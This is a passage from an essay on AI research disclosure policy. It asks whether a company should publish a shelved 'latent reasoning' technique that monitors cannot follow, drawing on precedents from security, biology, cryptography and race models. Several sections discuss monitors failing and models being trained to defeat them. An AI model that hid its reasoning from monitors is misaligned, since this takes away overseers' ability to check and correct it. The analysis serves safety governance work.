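1. Threat model: competitors could build capable models whose plans no monitor can follow.
2. Likelihood and scale of harm: at least three companies could use the method within a year, and a hidden failure in one of their models could affect millions of people.
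3. Possible mitigations: the company can publish its monitoring tools and remove the training settings from its report.
4. Level of disclosure: selected outside researchers may inspect the full results under an agreement.
5. Re-evaluation: the committee will look again in six months, or sooner if someone publishes a similar method.

A public log then records the level of disclosure, the kinds of material withheld, the re-evaluation date and the signatories' names. Anyone can challenge the restriction, the committee's independence or a failure to end the secrecy on time. A fresh committee, with at least half its members new to the case, hears the challenge. Navaie wants the signatories named because people take more care over a decision when their reputations depend on it.

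This procedure would need some adapting for a shelved capability, because Navaie wrote it for research that makes claims about safety. A company that drops a technique may have no such claim to publish, and even a brief log entry could create an idea hazard. Rivals would learn most of what they need from an entry like "Architecture for latent reasoning, withheld as dangerous." "Training method, withheld" would be safer and would still commit the company to a date and names.

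The procedure is also untested. Navaie tried out a different part of the proposal, a scoring system for papers, on eight alignment papers. A second person scored three of them, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well. This exercise did not test whether a committee would recognise a dangerous finding, whether outsiders would use the appeals or whether the log would leak. Navaie says the whole code still needs a trial in a real laboratory or journal, and expects companies to hesitate because the first to adopt it would take on burdens that its competitors avoid.

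### When secrecy is also profitable

Voting and averaging cancel out random errors, but not a bias that everyone shares. Suppose a warning would do one unit of good, but the company profits from silence, and this lowers every employee's estimate of that good by one unit. Each employee would then reject the warning 50% of the time, up from 16% without the bias. A majority of five employees would also reject it 50% of the time, up from 3%. Adding more employees to the vote wouldn't help, which is the best argument for giving outsiders a say.

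Google DeepMind's publication rules are an example of commercial secrecy in practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish. It held some papers back for six months and required researchers to get several approvals, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* explains that the embargo applied to work considered strategic. One researcher told the Financial Times, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ...".

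The reported motive was competition. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the scientists saw the rules as a way to protect the company's lead. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that DeepMind held back both work showing that its own models were weaker and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Managers blocked some papers on rivals' vulnerabilities to avoid looking hostile, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

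DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests. According to ITdaily, the company also said it still shared a great deal with academics but acknowledged that its policy had changed.

DeepMind did not present the embargo as a safety measure, but a safety embargo could look exactly the same from outside. OpenAI's secrecy about o1 gained it about four months, so a six-month embargo could protect much of a commercial lead. If three managers must all approve a paper, and each independently refuses 16% of useful papers by mistake, about 40% of useful papers won't come out.

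Self-interest can also favour publishing. A scientist told the Financial Times that being unable to publish is "a career killer", so researchers, like companies, may be too ready to believe that somebody else will soon announce a finding anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) recommends setting this excuse aside and asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. The answer can change the estimate of how long silence delays a finding's release. With 20 rival groups and one leak every two years, the delay is eight months if every group that makes the finding publishes it, but 20 months if nine in ten also keep quiet, not counting leaks from those quiet groups.

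### Telling safety from commerce

The easiest test of whether a company has given up a technique is whether the company still uses it in its products or internal research. A company that does might argue that it alone can use the technique safely. That could be true, but outsiders should ask for evidence that its safeguards are better than everyone else's. The test also has to cover the future, since a company that keeps the team together and waits for a rival to move first has only postponed using the technique.

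Willingness to accept outside review is harder to fake than a press release citing safety, because a reviewer might disagree with the company. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be acting for safety or for profit. If 80% of companies acting for safety would let an independent expert see the evidence, but only 20% of those acting for profit would, then the company's agreement should raise the observer's estimate that it is acting for safety from 50% to 80%. A press release would barely change that estimate, since almost any company can write one. The reviewer must be free to say that the secrecy is unjustified, and the company shouldn't be able to replace a reviewer who says so.

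The conditions a company has agreed to for ending its secrecy are also evidence of its motive. A company concerned about safety would publish when the danger changes, for example when a monitor can read latent reasoning or there is proof that the technique is already public, whereas one protecting its business would wait for its next product launch or until it loses its lead. A fixed period of six months fits either motive, so the company should explain how it chose the length.

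A company with a safety motive should be selective about what it hides. It would withhold the method for building the capability but release its monitoring tools and its evidence of danger, even if these helped competitors or embarrassed it. Google, for example, had promised at an international summit to report publicly on its models' capabilities and risks. But Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports that it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document describing how a model was built and tested, and published a simplified six-page version three weeks later. When a company is late with safety evidence it promised to publish, protecting the public is an unlikely explanation, though the delay doesn't prove that Google was hiding a danger.

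Many companies will have both safety and commercial motives, and a profitable secret can still be worth keeping. A company that fails these tests may be right about the danger, but its own estimates of harm and delay deserve less weight. It should let people who gain nothing from the secret decide how long to keep it.

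## How computer security, biology and cryptography handle dangerous findings

In computer security, the person who finds a fault in a product usually sets a deadline and publishes once it has passed. The company that made the product doesn't decide how long the fault stays secret. Biologists and cryptographers have no rule this definite, mainly because the dangers they find are harder to remove.

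### Ninety days to fix a flaw

*Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) summarises an old dispute about whether to publish security flaws. One side held that publishing a flaw shows attackers how to exploit it. The "full disclosure" movement replied that people can't protect themselves from a flaw they haven't heard of, and that publicity pushes the maker to fix it. The field settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, then tells the public after a set period.

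Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in software made by Google and other companies, gives the maker 90 days to release a patch (a correction to the code). If the maker does so, the team waits another 30 days before publishing details of the flaw, so that users can install the patch. If not, the team publishes when the 90 days are up. The deadline is seven days when attackers are already using the flaw.

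The deadline exists because makers otherwise have little reason to hurry, even though an attacker may find the flaw at any time. Repairs take up engineers' time, and a flaw that nobody knows about doesn't hurt sales. Project Zero reported that makers took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws it sent them in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

A fixed deadline can also do harm. In January 2015 Project Zero published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft was due to release the patch, although Microsoft had asked it to wait. Google then added a 14-day grace period for patches that were nearly ready.

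Hardware flaws take longer to deal with. In June 2017 researchers told Intel and other chip makers about Spectre, a flaw in how processors run instructions ahead of time. Several teams independently found a related flaw called Meltdown. The industry kept both secret for about seven months while engineers changed operating systems. The news came out several days earlier than planned, after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux.

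Under coordinated disclosure, secrecy ends on a known date unless someone can justify an extension. Under Conjecture's rules, by contrast, a secret lasted until everyone involved agreed to end it.

### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Coordinated disclosure works well for software because software has several features that other fields lack. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, by Shevlane and Dafoe, describes these features and compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

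How much disclosure helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. The people who gain most are in what the paper calls a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply a finding but not to discover it. How much disclosure helps defenders depends on whether they already know about the danger and how many more people would work on a solution once they heard about it. A solution also has to exist and reach everyone who needs it.

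Software does well on nearly all of these criteria. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also quite likely to find the flaw themselves, so keeping it secret offers less protection.

Publishing flaws works much less well for door locks than for software. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. There was no simple and complete remedy short of giving up the master-key system, and someone would have had to change locks by hand all over the world. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. He had followed the customs of computer security in a field where repairs are slow. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, since the design of a centrifuge doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

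Shevlane and Dafoe wrote after the argument over GPT-2, in which both sides drew on software security practices. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Aaron Gokaslan, who helped to replicate the model, criticised OpenAI for waiting several months, pointing out that software embargoes often last only about one.

The paper warns that these lessons may not carry over to AI, because its misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals had already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. That fraud works because people recognise each other by voice, a habit nobody can patch. Detectors offer only limited help. When the team behind Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, removed the articles that a detector caught, the rest were harder to detect. The paper tentatively concludes that publishing AI research will harm security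 on balance in a significant fraction of cases. It leaves out the economic and scientific benefits of publishing, so this conclusion alone does not make the case for secrecy.

### Bird flu and a toxin

Biologists normally publish their methods in full and take many of their precautions before publication. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, note that specialist organisations classify microorganisms by risk, and that review boards assess proposals for research on people before the work begins. It has proved much harder to decide what to do with a dangerous result once it exists.

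In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. The teams wanted to know whether mutations could make it spread easily between people, and which ones health agencies should watch for.

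That December a US biosecurity advisory board recommended publishing the general conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The journals *Science* and *Nature* were willing to consider this if the government found a way to give the details to scientists who needed them. No such system existed, and export controls and freedom-of-information law made it hard for officials to set one up. In February 2012 participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

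The US board met again in March and reversed its advice after seeing revised manuscripts and hearing new evidence about the risks and benefits. Fouchier had also made clear that his virus did not kill the ferrets that caught it through the air. The board backed Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. One dissenter, Michael Osterholm, complained that the meeting had been set up to produce that result. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

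Redaction was reasonable but came too late. Fouchier had announced his main result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so rivals and would-be attackers already knew that the experiment could succeed. Only the method was still secret, and nobody had prepared a way to share it with only selected people. A company that intends to show a shelved method to a few outsiders should settle the legal arrangements before it develops the method.

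The botulinum case shows the danger of restricting a finding before enough people have checked it. In 2013 scientists at California's public health department reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin, the first in about 40 years, found in a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxins are among the most poisonous substances known, and the team's tests suggested that existing antitoxins did not work against this one. The team published its findings but withheld the toxin's gene sequence until a treatment was available.

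Other laboratories later found that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types, A and F. By 2015 a team including federal scientists had shown that existing antitoxin against type A neutralised it, so there had been no need to wait for a new treatment. The condition for ending the secrecy was sensible, but it relied on a test result that turned out to be misleading. If more laboratories had been able to examine the toxin at the start, they might have noticed this sooner. A company that shelves a model because its monitors fail should likewise let outside specialists try their own monitors on it.

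### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group of scientists publicly gave up research toward creating mirror bacteria and explained why. Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Natural proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, while DNA and RNA contain right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and short stretches of DNA. Synthetic biologists had hoped to build a whole mirror bacterium, partly out of curiosity about how life works and partly because mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which could make them useful as drugs.

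Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, was working towards a mirror cell. She stopped after talking to specialists in other fields about what such a cell might do. She and 37 co-authors published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The co-authors included immunologists, ecologists and scientists who, like her, had once wanted to build mirror cells.

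The main concern in "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" was immunity. Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shape of their molecules, and they cut up foreign proteins to prepare a targeted response. Mirror proteins have the wrong shape for many of these receptors and resist the enzymes that do the cutting, so a mirror bacterium might grow inside people, animals and plants with little resistance. Outside the body, viruses that normally infect bacteria could not infect it, and many predators might be unable to digest it. It would need food it could use, but some nutrients have no handedness, and according to the paper, many environments would contain enough of them.

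Antibiotics might save some patients infected with mirror bacteria, but nobody could treat whole ecosystems. The authors also didn't trust engineered safeguards, such as making the bacteria depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, because accidents or deliberate changes could defeat them. They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without strong evidence that they would not be exceptionally dangerous, and asked funders not to support attempts.

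They gave several reasons for making all this public. They thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and would take large investments and major technical advances, so there was time to prevent it and a reader was unlikely to be able to act on the warning soon. Prevention would require cooperation among scientists, funders, companies and governments in many countries, who could hardly work together on a danger they didn't know about. The group also wanted others to check its reasoning. Many of its members had started out sceptical that mirror bacteria posed a serious risk, and the group invited further scrutiny and promised to hold discussions in 2025.

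Silence would also have achieved less than it might for a secret technique, because scientists had discussed mirror organisms in print for years and some were openly working towards them for harmless reasons. If Adamala had dropped the project without a warning, her colleagues might have carried on. Publishing the warning still created an attention hazard, because anyone looking for a catastrophic weapon could learn from it that experts regard mirror organisms as one. Adamala and her co-authors accepted that hazard when nobody was close to being able to build such a weapon. Their argument would be weaker if a small team could build a mirror cell in a year.

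Their openness started the debate they wanted, but it did not settle where research should stop. Scientists held follow-up meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and few people there or elsewhere defended making a whole mirror bacterium. The disagreement was about steps towards one, especially the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that would make mirror proteins. It could produce long-lasting drugs much more cheaply than chemists can, but it would also be a large part of what a mirror cell needs. Ting Zhu, a leading researcher on mirror molecules in China, argued in *Nature* that this chemistry is a long way from creating life and that restricting it would sacrifice useful work.

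In January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists listed mirror life among its reasons for the latest setting of the Doomsday Clock, and noted that governments still had no agreed plan for dealing with it. The warning about mirror life has so far depended on scientists and funders choosing to hold back. They give up fairly little by doing so, because no company was close to selling a mirror cell.

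Mirror life is the best precedent for an AI company that wants to refuse a technique and speak openly about it, but the biologists had no working method to protect. They could explain in detail why mirror bacteria would be dangerous without telling anyone how to make them, because nobody knew how. A company that has tested latent reasoning does know how to build it, and its rivals could use the method within months. The company can still explain the danger openly, as the biologists did, without publishing its results.

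The biologists also went public early, which made it safer to say more. A company that foresees a danger before running the experiment is in the same position. For this reason, Whittlestone and Ovadya suggest assessing risks at the start of AI research, though they admit this is difficult when the aim is a very general ability with many uses.

### Google proves that it has a secret attack

Cryptographers have strong reasons to publish. They try to design systems that stay secure even when an enemy knows everything except the key, and they trust a system only after many people have failed to break it. When someone does find a weakness, though, there may be no quick repair, and every organisation that uses the system may have to replace it, which can take years.

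Google faced this problem with elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects much of the internet and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it, but nobody has built one. In mid-2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney found a much more efficient way to perform the most demanding step of the attack. He describes what followed in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026). He had published similar improvements before, but this time people questioned whether he should. If quantum computers arrived within a few years, some companies might not replace their cryptography in time, and the details could help attackers more than defenders.

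In March 2026, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues compromised in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* by publishing the resources the attack would need but not the circuits, the sequences of operations a quantum computer would carry out. They estimated that a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a key in about nine minutes after preparation, a nearly 20-fold reduction in the size of the machine. Defenders needed to know this because anyone who overestimated the difficulty might delay switching to quantum-resistant cryptography. The team argued that withholding the circuits was consistent with coordinated disclosure, which allows longer embargoes for flaws that are hard to fix.

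Outsiders had no reason to trust the figures, and Babbush and colleagues worried that unsupported claims could themselves damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. They therefore published a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing why. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) gives a simple example. Someone can prove that they ran a program on two secret numbers that add up to 5 without revealing whether the numbers were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

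In Google's version, the circuit was secret. A public program tested it on about 9,000 random inputs and counted the resources the circuit used. The program derived the inputs from the circuit itself, which made it very hard for Google to choose easy tests. Anyone could then check a short proof that the program had run correctly and that some circuit had passed.

Trail of Bits, a security company, soon found bugs in Google's checking program and used them to forge a proof of an even better circuit, one that supposedly needed none of the most resource-intensive operations. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims stood. But people who rely on a zero-knowledge proof still have to trust the software that checks it.

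The secret lasted about two months after the announcement. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, openly described circuits that needed about 1.5% more qubits than Google's and 6.5–10% fewer of the resource-intensive operations. He worked from Google's earlier papers, one of which had explained the key trick for a different purpose four months before the announcement. Gidney had expected something like this because circuits for different tasks share building blocks, so a team that wants to keep one circuit secret has to keep others secret too.

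More than a hundred people, many working with AI agents, then competed in an open contest to improve this kind of circuit, and each could build on the others' published entries. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 July the best entry scored less than half as much as Google's circuit on a combined measure of size and running time. The comparison is approximate because the contest set a slightly different task. Justin Drake co-wrote both this paper and Google's.

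Gidney now thinks such results should simply be published. Announcing a secret solution draws attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments can also learn from a proof whom to threaten for the answer. Gidney had held the idea for about ten months before the announcement without anyone else publishing it, but it stayed secret for only two more months afterwards. This is what Bostrom's account of idea hazards would predict, although Google's earlier paper and other researchers' progress also made the solution easier to find.

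Trail of Bits also objects that proof of a weakness may persuade people to act, but does not replace disclosing the full details. In software, defenders eventually get those details, usually 30 days after a patch.

A proof of this kind would show rivals that a shelved technique works, which an AI company that gives up latent reasoning, for example, usually wants to avoid. Google wanted everybody to know that its attack worked, because defenders had to plan around the resources it required.

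### What AI companies did with cryptographic findings

Later in 2026, AI models began finding weaknesses in cryptography. Google DeepMind announced in November that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in an outdated version of RSA that uses 1024-bit keys. According to a report on Digg, one gets round older protections for digital signatures and the other concerns breaking keys in bulk. DeepMind had little reason to hide that such weaknesses existed, because longer keys had been available for years and standards bodies had long advised against 1024-bit ones. A warning therefore mainly affected those who had failed to upgrade.

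Anthropic's findings concerned newer systems, the post-quantum standards meant to replace systems that a quantum computer could break. Several of these standards are based on lattice cryptography, and the main result was a quantum attack on some of the structured lattices they use. Anthropic showed its results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them on 30 November. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), it also told the US government beforehand.

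CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained why the attack was not an emergency. Against the current standards, it would take vastly more computation than previously known attacks, which were themselves far out of practical reach. Even 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations, a number with more than 300 digits, would be far too few. The result matters because it shows that security would grow much more slowly than expected if designers enlarged the lattices in a particular way. The expert panel thought others would probably improve the attack soon, but it was unclear whether any improvement would threaten the standards.

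Publishing after only two weeks was reasonable because nobody could use the attack, and publication let more cryptographers work out whether a practical one was possible. The panel advised organisations to keep moving to the post-quantum standards, choose the highest security level they could, and combine schemes based on different mathematics. It also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted and how much effort they had put in. Reports of failed attacks help defenders learn which systems are strong, whereas reports of failed experiments on a dangerous AI technique help rivals avoid dead ends.

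A separate set of discoveries is still secret. On 2 December US agencies said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some cryptography now in use but do not pose "an immediate and widespread threat". The National Security Agency told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum systems. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new, valid and unrelated to Anthropic's lattice work. The official had learned of it through classified channels and would not say which algorithms it affected.

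On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that they had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. *OpenAI与Anthropic就密码学领域最新进展发表联合声明* (吕, 2026) adds that the companies had restricted access to the results and were withholding their methods and the dates of discovery for now.

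Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, describes online speculation that common encryption was completely broken and that banks would be exposed within days or weeks. Neither the companies nor the government had said whether the findings broke any system or only weakened the mathematics behind it. Stating on the first day how severe the findings were might have prevented some of this alarm without helping attackers much.

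Even so, the secrecy is easier to defend than Google's was, because the public can act without knowing the details. Post-quantum standards already exist and, according to Anthropic, do not share the weaknesses, so an organisation that switches to them is protected whichever older algorithm is affected. Both companies brought forward their own switch to the first half of 2027. But the secret may not last until then, because two laboratories found weaknesses within a few months of each other and, as they acknowledged in their statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research.

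### A forgone capability has no patch

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors make a weaker case for disclosing a shelved AI technique than for disclosing a software flaw or a weak cipher. Their framework mainly covers deliberate attacks, whereas the main danger from latent reasoning is that a developer will use it carelessly. An appendix to *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* applies the same factors to careless use.

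Well-funded laboratories just behind the leader could make the most use of a published method, because they have the chips and engineers to apply it and may not have discovered it themselves. Who benefits also depends on what the company publishes. The basic insight helps strong laboratories most, because they can write the code themselves. Publishing the code helps weaker groups, and releasing a trained model helps those that cannot afford the training.

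Publication would help defenders somewhat. People who study monitoring already know about latent reasoning in general, but evidence that it works well could lead more of them to work on the problem. They would still need a monitor that works. Monitors that translate a model's internal steps into words have had mixed results, and a developer might train a model in ways that defeat them, much as Grover's surviving articles evaded its detector. Even a good monitor would protect people only if every developer using the technique chose to run it, because nobody can install one in a competitor's data centre the way security patches are installed automatically on phones.

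A fixed disclosure deadline is a poor fit for an AI capability, mainly because other developers want to have the capability, whereas a software maker wants to remove a flaw. Instructions for exploiting a flaw lose most of their value once users install a patch, but a better training method is just as useful and dangerous 90 days later.

Coordinated disclosure also needs someone who can fix the problem. Someone who finds a flaw in Windows can tell Microsoft, which controls the code and gains nothing from the attack. For a shelved AI technique, the closest equivalents to Microsoft are rival developers, who might use it themselves. An outside safety institute could study the danger but not remove it. The comparison with software works much better for a flaw in a model that people already use, such as a prompt that defeats its safeguards, because the developer can change the model.

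The cryptography cases are also an imperfect comparison. A replacement was ready, so officials could tell everyone to switch without saying what was wrong. Developers who want cheaper and stronger reasoning have no equally attractive safe alternative, and telling them to avoid latent reasoning "for reasons we cannot discuss" would probably make them curious about it.

Each field also has institutions that decide or advise on how to handle dangerous findings, such as coordinating centres, biosecurity boards and standards bodies. AI developers have few equivalents for unpublished techniques. Whittlestone and Ovadya thought that established procedures would stop laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse to keep advances to themselves. Without such procedures, a company can use the term "responsible disclosure" and set its own deadline for disclosing.

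| Finding | Who can fix the danger | How fast | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | The maker | Weeks | Tell the maker, then publish, commonly after 90 days |
| Hardware flaw | Chip and system makers | Months or years | The same, with a longer embargo |
| More dangerous pathogen or toxin | Health agencies, vaccine and drug developers | Months to many years, sometimes never | Review the research early and usually publish; withhold details in rare cases |
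| Mirror bacteria | Scientists and funders, by not making them | Now, while they are still out of reach | Refuse to make them and publish the reasons |
| Weakness in cryptography | Standards bodies and every organisation that uses it | Years, even with a replacement ready | Publish theoretical attacks; increasingly, withhold practical ones and urge people to switch |
| Forgone AI capability | Nobody alone; monitoring researchers and regulators can reduce it | Unknown | No settled norm; the comparison favours warning of the danger and withholding the method |

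## Choosing what to reveal, and to whom

A company that decides to warn of a danger but withhold the method still has to choose how much to say and whom to tell. Disclosure options range from total silence to full publication, and a company can combine some of them.

### Telling nobody, or only a few people

Total silence protects all four layers of information. Rivals get no hint that the technique works, so they have to find their own reason to look for it and their own way to build it. But nobody outside the company can check its judgement, prepare a defence or decide to refuse the technique too. A rival that later makes the same discovery won't know that another team already made it and thought it too dangerous. Silence suits an insight that is rare, that few people inside the company understand, and that outsiders could do little to defend against.

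Telling an outside evaluator gets the company a second opinion at fairly low risk. As Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), developers can probably delude themselves more easily about an AI's safety than about its capabilities, because they get more objective feedback on capabilities. An evaluator who hears from several companies may also notice that two of them have shelved the same technique. Neither company could know this alone, and it means the technique is less rare than each thinks.

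Anthropic has used this option for its risk assessments. It redacted passages of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) that would help people misuse its models, or that would reveal commercial secrets without enough benefit to the public. It showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. For a later report, METR also received a document that the public didn't see. An evaluator can keep a company's secrets and still publish useful criticism. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), for example, reported that Anthropic had based its judgement of its models' research abilities mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

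A government regulator has more power to act on what it hears, but it may also want the capability for itself. Bostrom notes that openness about capabilities makes it easier for a government to see when and where to take over an AI project. If only the law could stop rivals from using the technique, a company should tell a regulator, but it can often begin by describing the danger without revealing the method.

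The most direct way to stop rival companies from using the technique is to tell them about it under a mutual promise not to use it, but this also informs the people best able to copy it. The company should therefore get the promise first. It could propose a general rule, such as "no models whose reasoning a monitor cannot follow", and discuss its results only with companies that have accepted the rule, if at all. The rule should cover something outsiders can test, because a company could break a promise about its private experiments without anyone noticing. The companies will also need legal advice, since competition law restricts what competitors may agree not to develop. This option fits a field with a few leading companies that all fear the same danger.

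### Telling everyone something

A company can announce that it refuses a technique without giving any results. "We will not build models whose reasoning we cannot read" is a promise that customers, legislators and the company's own staff can hold it to, and that rivals can join. Biologists made this kind of announcement about mirror life before anyone could create it. An announcement that rules out five kinds of architecture reveals almost nothing about which one the company tested, but one that names a specific design reveals a lot. This option suits a danger that people can understand without seeing the results.

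Announcing that the technique works, without explaining how, makes the warning harder to dismiss, but rivals also learn that a long and expensive search will succeed. After such announcements, o1's lead lasted about four months, and Google's quantum circuits stayed secret for about two. Google could justify that risk because defenders needed to prepare for the attack. A company that has shelved latent reasoning rarely has a similar justification, since people can study how to monitor the technique without knowing how much it improved the company's test scores.

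If the company publishes after a delay, defenders get time to prepare and other researchers eventually get the method. The delay has to be long enough for defenders to finish something useful. A year makes sense if somebody is building a monitor and will probably have it working by then. Otherwise the company releases the same danger a year later, perhaps when chips are cheaper and more groups can use the method.

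Full publication lets outsiders find mistakes and build defences fastest, but the company can never take it back. It makes sense when the technique turns out to be harmless, when rivals already have it, or when defenders can't study it without the details.

### Whether rivals are safer when they know

Announcing a refusal helps create a norm, but it also shows rivals which technique might be worth pursuing. An engineer at a rival company may take latent reasoning more seriously after reading that a leading laboratory has ruled it out, but the engineer's chief executive may find it easier to refuse the technique once another company has done so. If the laboratory keeps its refusal secret, it avoids encouraging the engineer but can't make the chief executive's decision easier.

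Formal models of technology races address part of this problem by examining whether competitors take more care when they know how far along the others are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins, where a team's score is its capability minus its safety level. Going from full precautions to none therefore adds one point. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

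A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

When every team knows every team's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a leader who is half a point ahead accepts a 50% chance of disaster to stay in front. When each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses a safety level of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Weak teams then take the most risk, but a weak team can win only if all the others are weaker. When no team knows even its own capability, every team chooses a safety level of μ/(en).

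The formulas give these chances of disaster for four teams, such as a company and three rivals:

| Situation | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity, large differences in capability (e = 1, μ = 4) | 0% | 20% | 39% |
| Half the enmity, smaller differences (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 50% | 68% | 61% |

In the first row, revealing every team's progress nearly doubles the danger compared with letting each team know only its own, while in the second row it makes the race slightly safer. Armstrong and colleagues stressed the harmful case and called it an example of an information hazard. They also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement.

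The harmful result depends heavily on the assumption that the team with the highest score always wins. In a close race, the slightest cut in safety then decides the outcome. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck in a race between two states. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, the chance that state i beats state j is

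exp(m × kᵢ) / (exp(m × kᵢ) + exp(m × kⱼ)).

The number m measures how reliably a small lead wins the race. If two evenly matched states take the same precautions and one then gives up half a point of safety, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 62% when m is 1, but to 95% when m is 6.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In their main numerical example, private knowledge becomes safer once m, the measure of decisiveness, passes about 6. When luck plays a large part, close rivals gain little by cutting corners, and states that can see they are far behind try less hard. Under private knowledge, a weak state doesn't know how far behind it is and may keep taking risks. They expect races to become more decisive as a technology matures, so sharing information about progress is safer early on than near the end.

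Historical cases illustrate how disclosure can affect a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of a huge missile industry without proving that it existed. American officials thought they were far behind and built missiles quickly. When they learned the truth in 1961, the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Sputnik, by contrast, was public proof of a small Soviet lead in space, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race.

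Four hand-picked cases can't test a model, and the paper acknowledges that the space race was less dangerous than many other races. The missile case still suggests that an unproven hint of a breakthrough can be worse than silence or proof, because rivals may imagine a larger lead than the company has.

Both models leave out the main reason for withholding a technique, which is that revealing it can help rivals catch up. Capability is fixed in the models, so news about a leader only changes how rivals behave. News that latent reasoning works would also help them catch up, which makes announcing it more dangerous than the models imply. The competitors in the models also can't choose what to disclose or promise not to use a technique. In the basic models, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's tests cause one too, the states took fewer precautions,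 because each got less of the benefit of its own care. AI is closer to this version, since several companies deploy powerful AI systems at once.

### What a lead is for

Bostrom's 2017 paper deals more directly with publishing a method, though it has no equations. He asked how openness would affect two problems: making advanced AI do what its designers intend, and ensuring that whoever controls it serves the common good. He worried most that openness would make the race closer, because competitors with the same algorithms would be separated only by computing power and data.

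A close race makes it hard to pause. Suppose the last part of the safety work takes six months and can begin only when the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with a year's lead can do that work, but one with a month's lead would fall behind someone less careful. A close race also makes it hard to use any safety measure that weakens the AI. Bostrom's example is a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one.

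Reasoning in readable text may be a handicap of this kind. If latent reasoning is cheaper to run and more capable, a company that refuses to use it needs some other advantage to stay competitive. If the company also publishes the method, its rivals gain the advantage it gave up, and it may soon feel forced to use the method itself.

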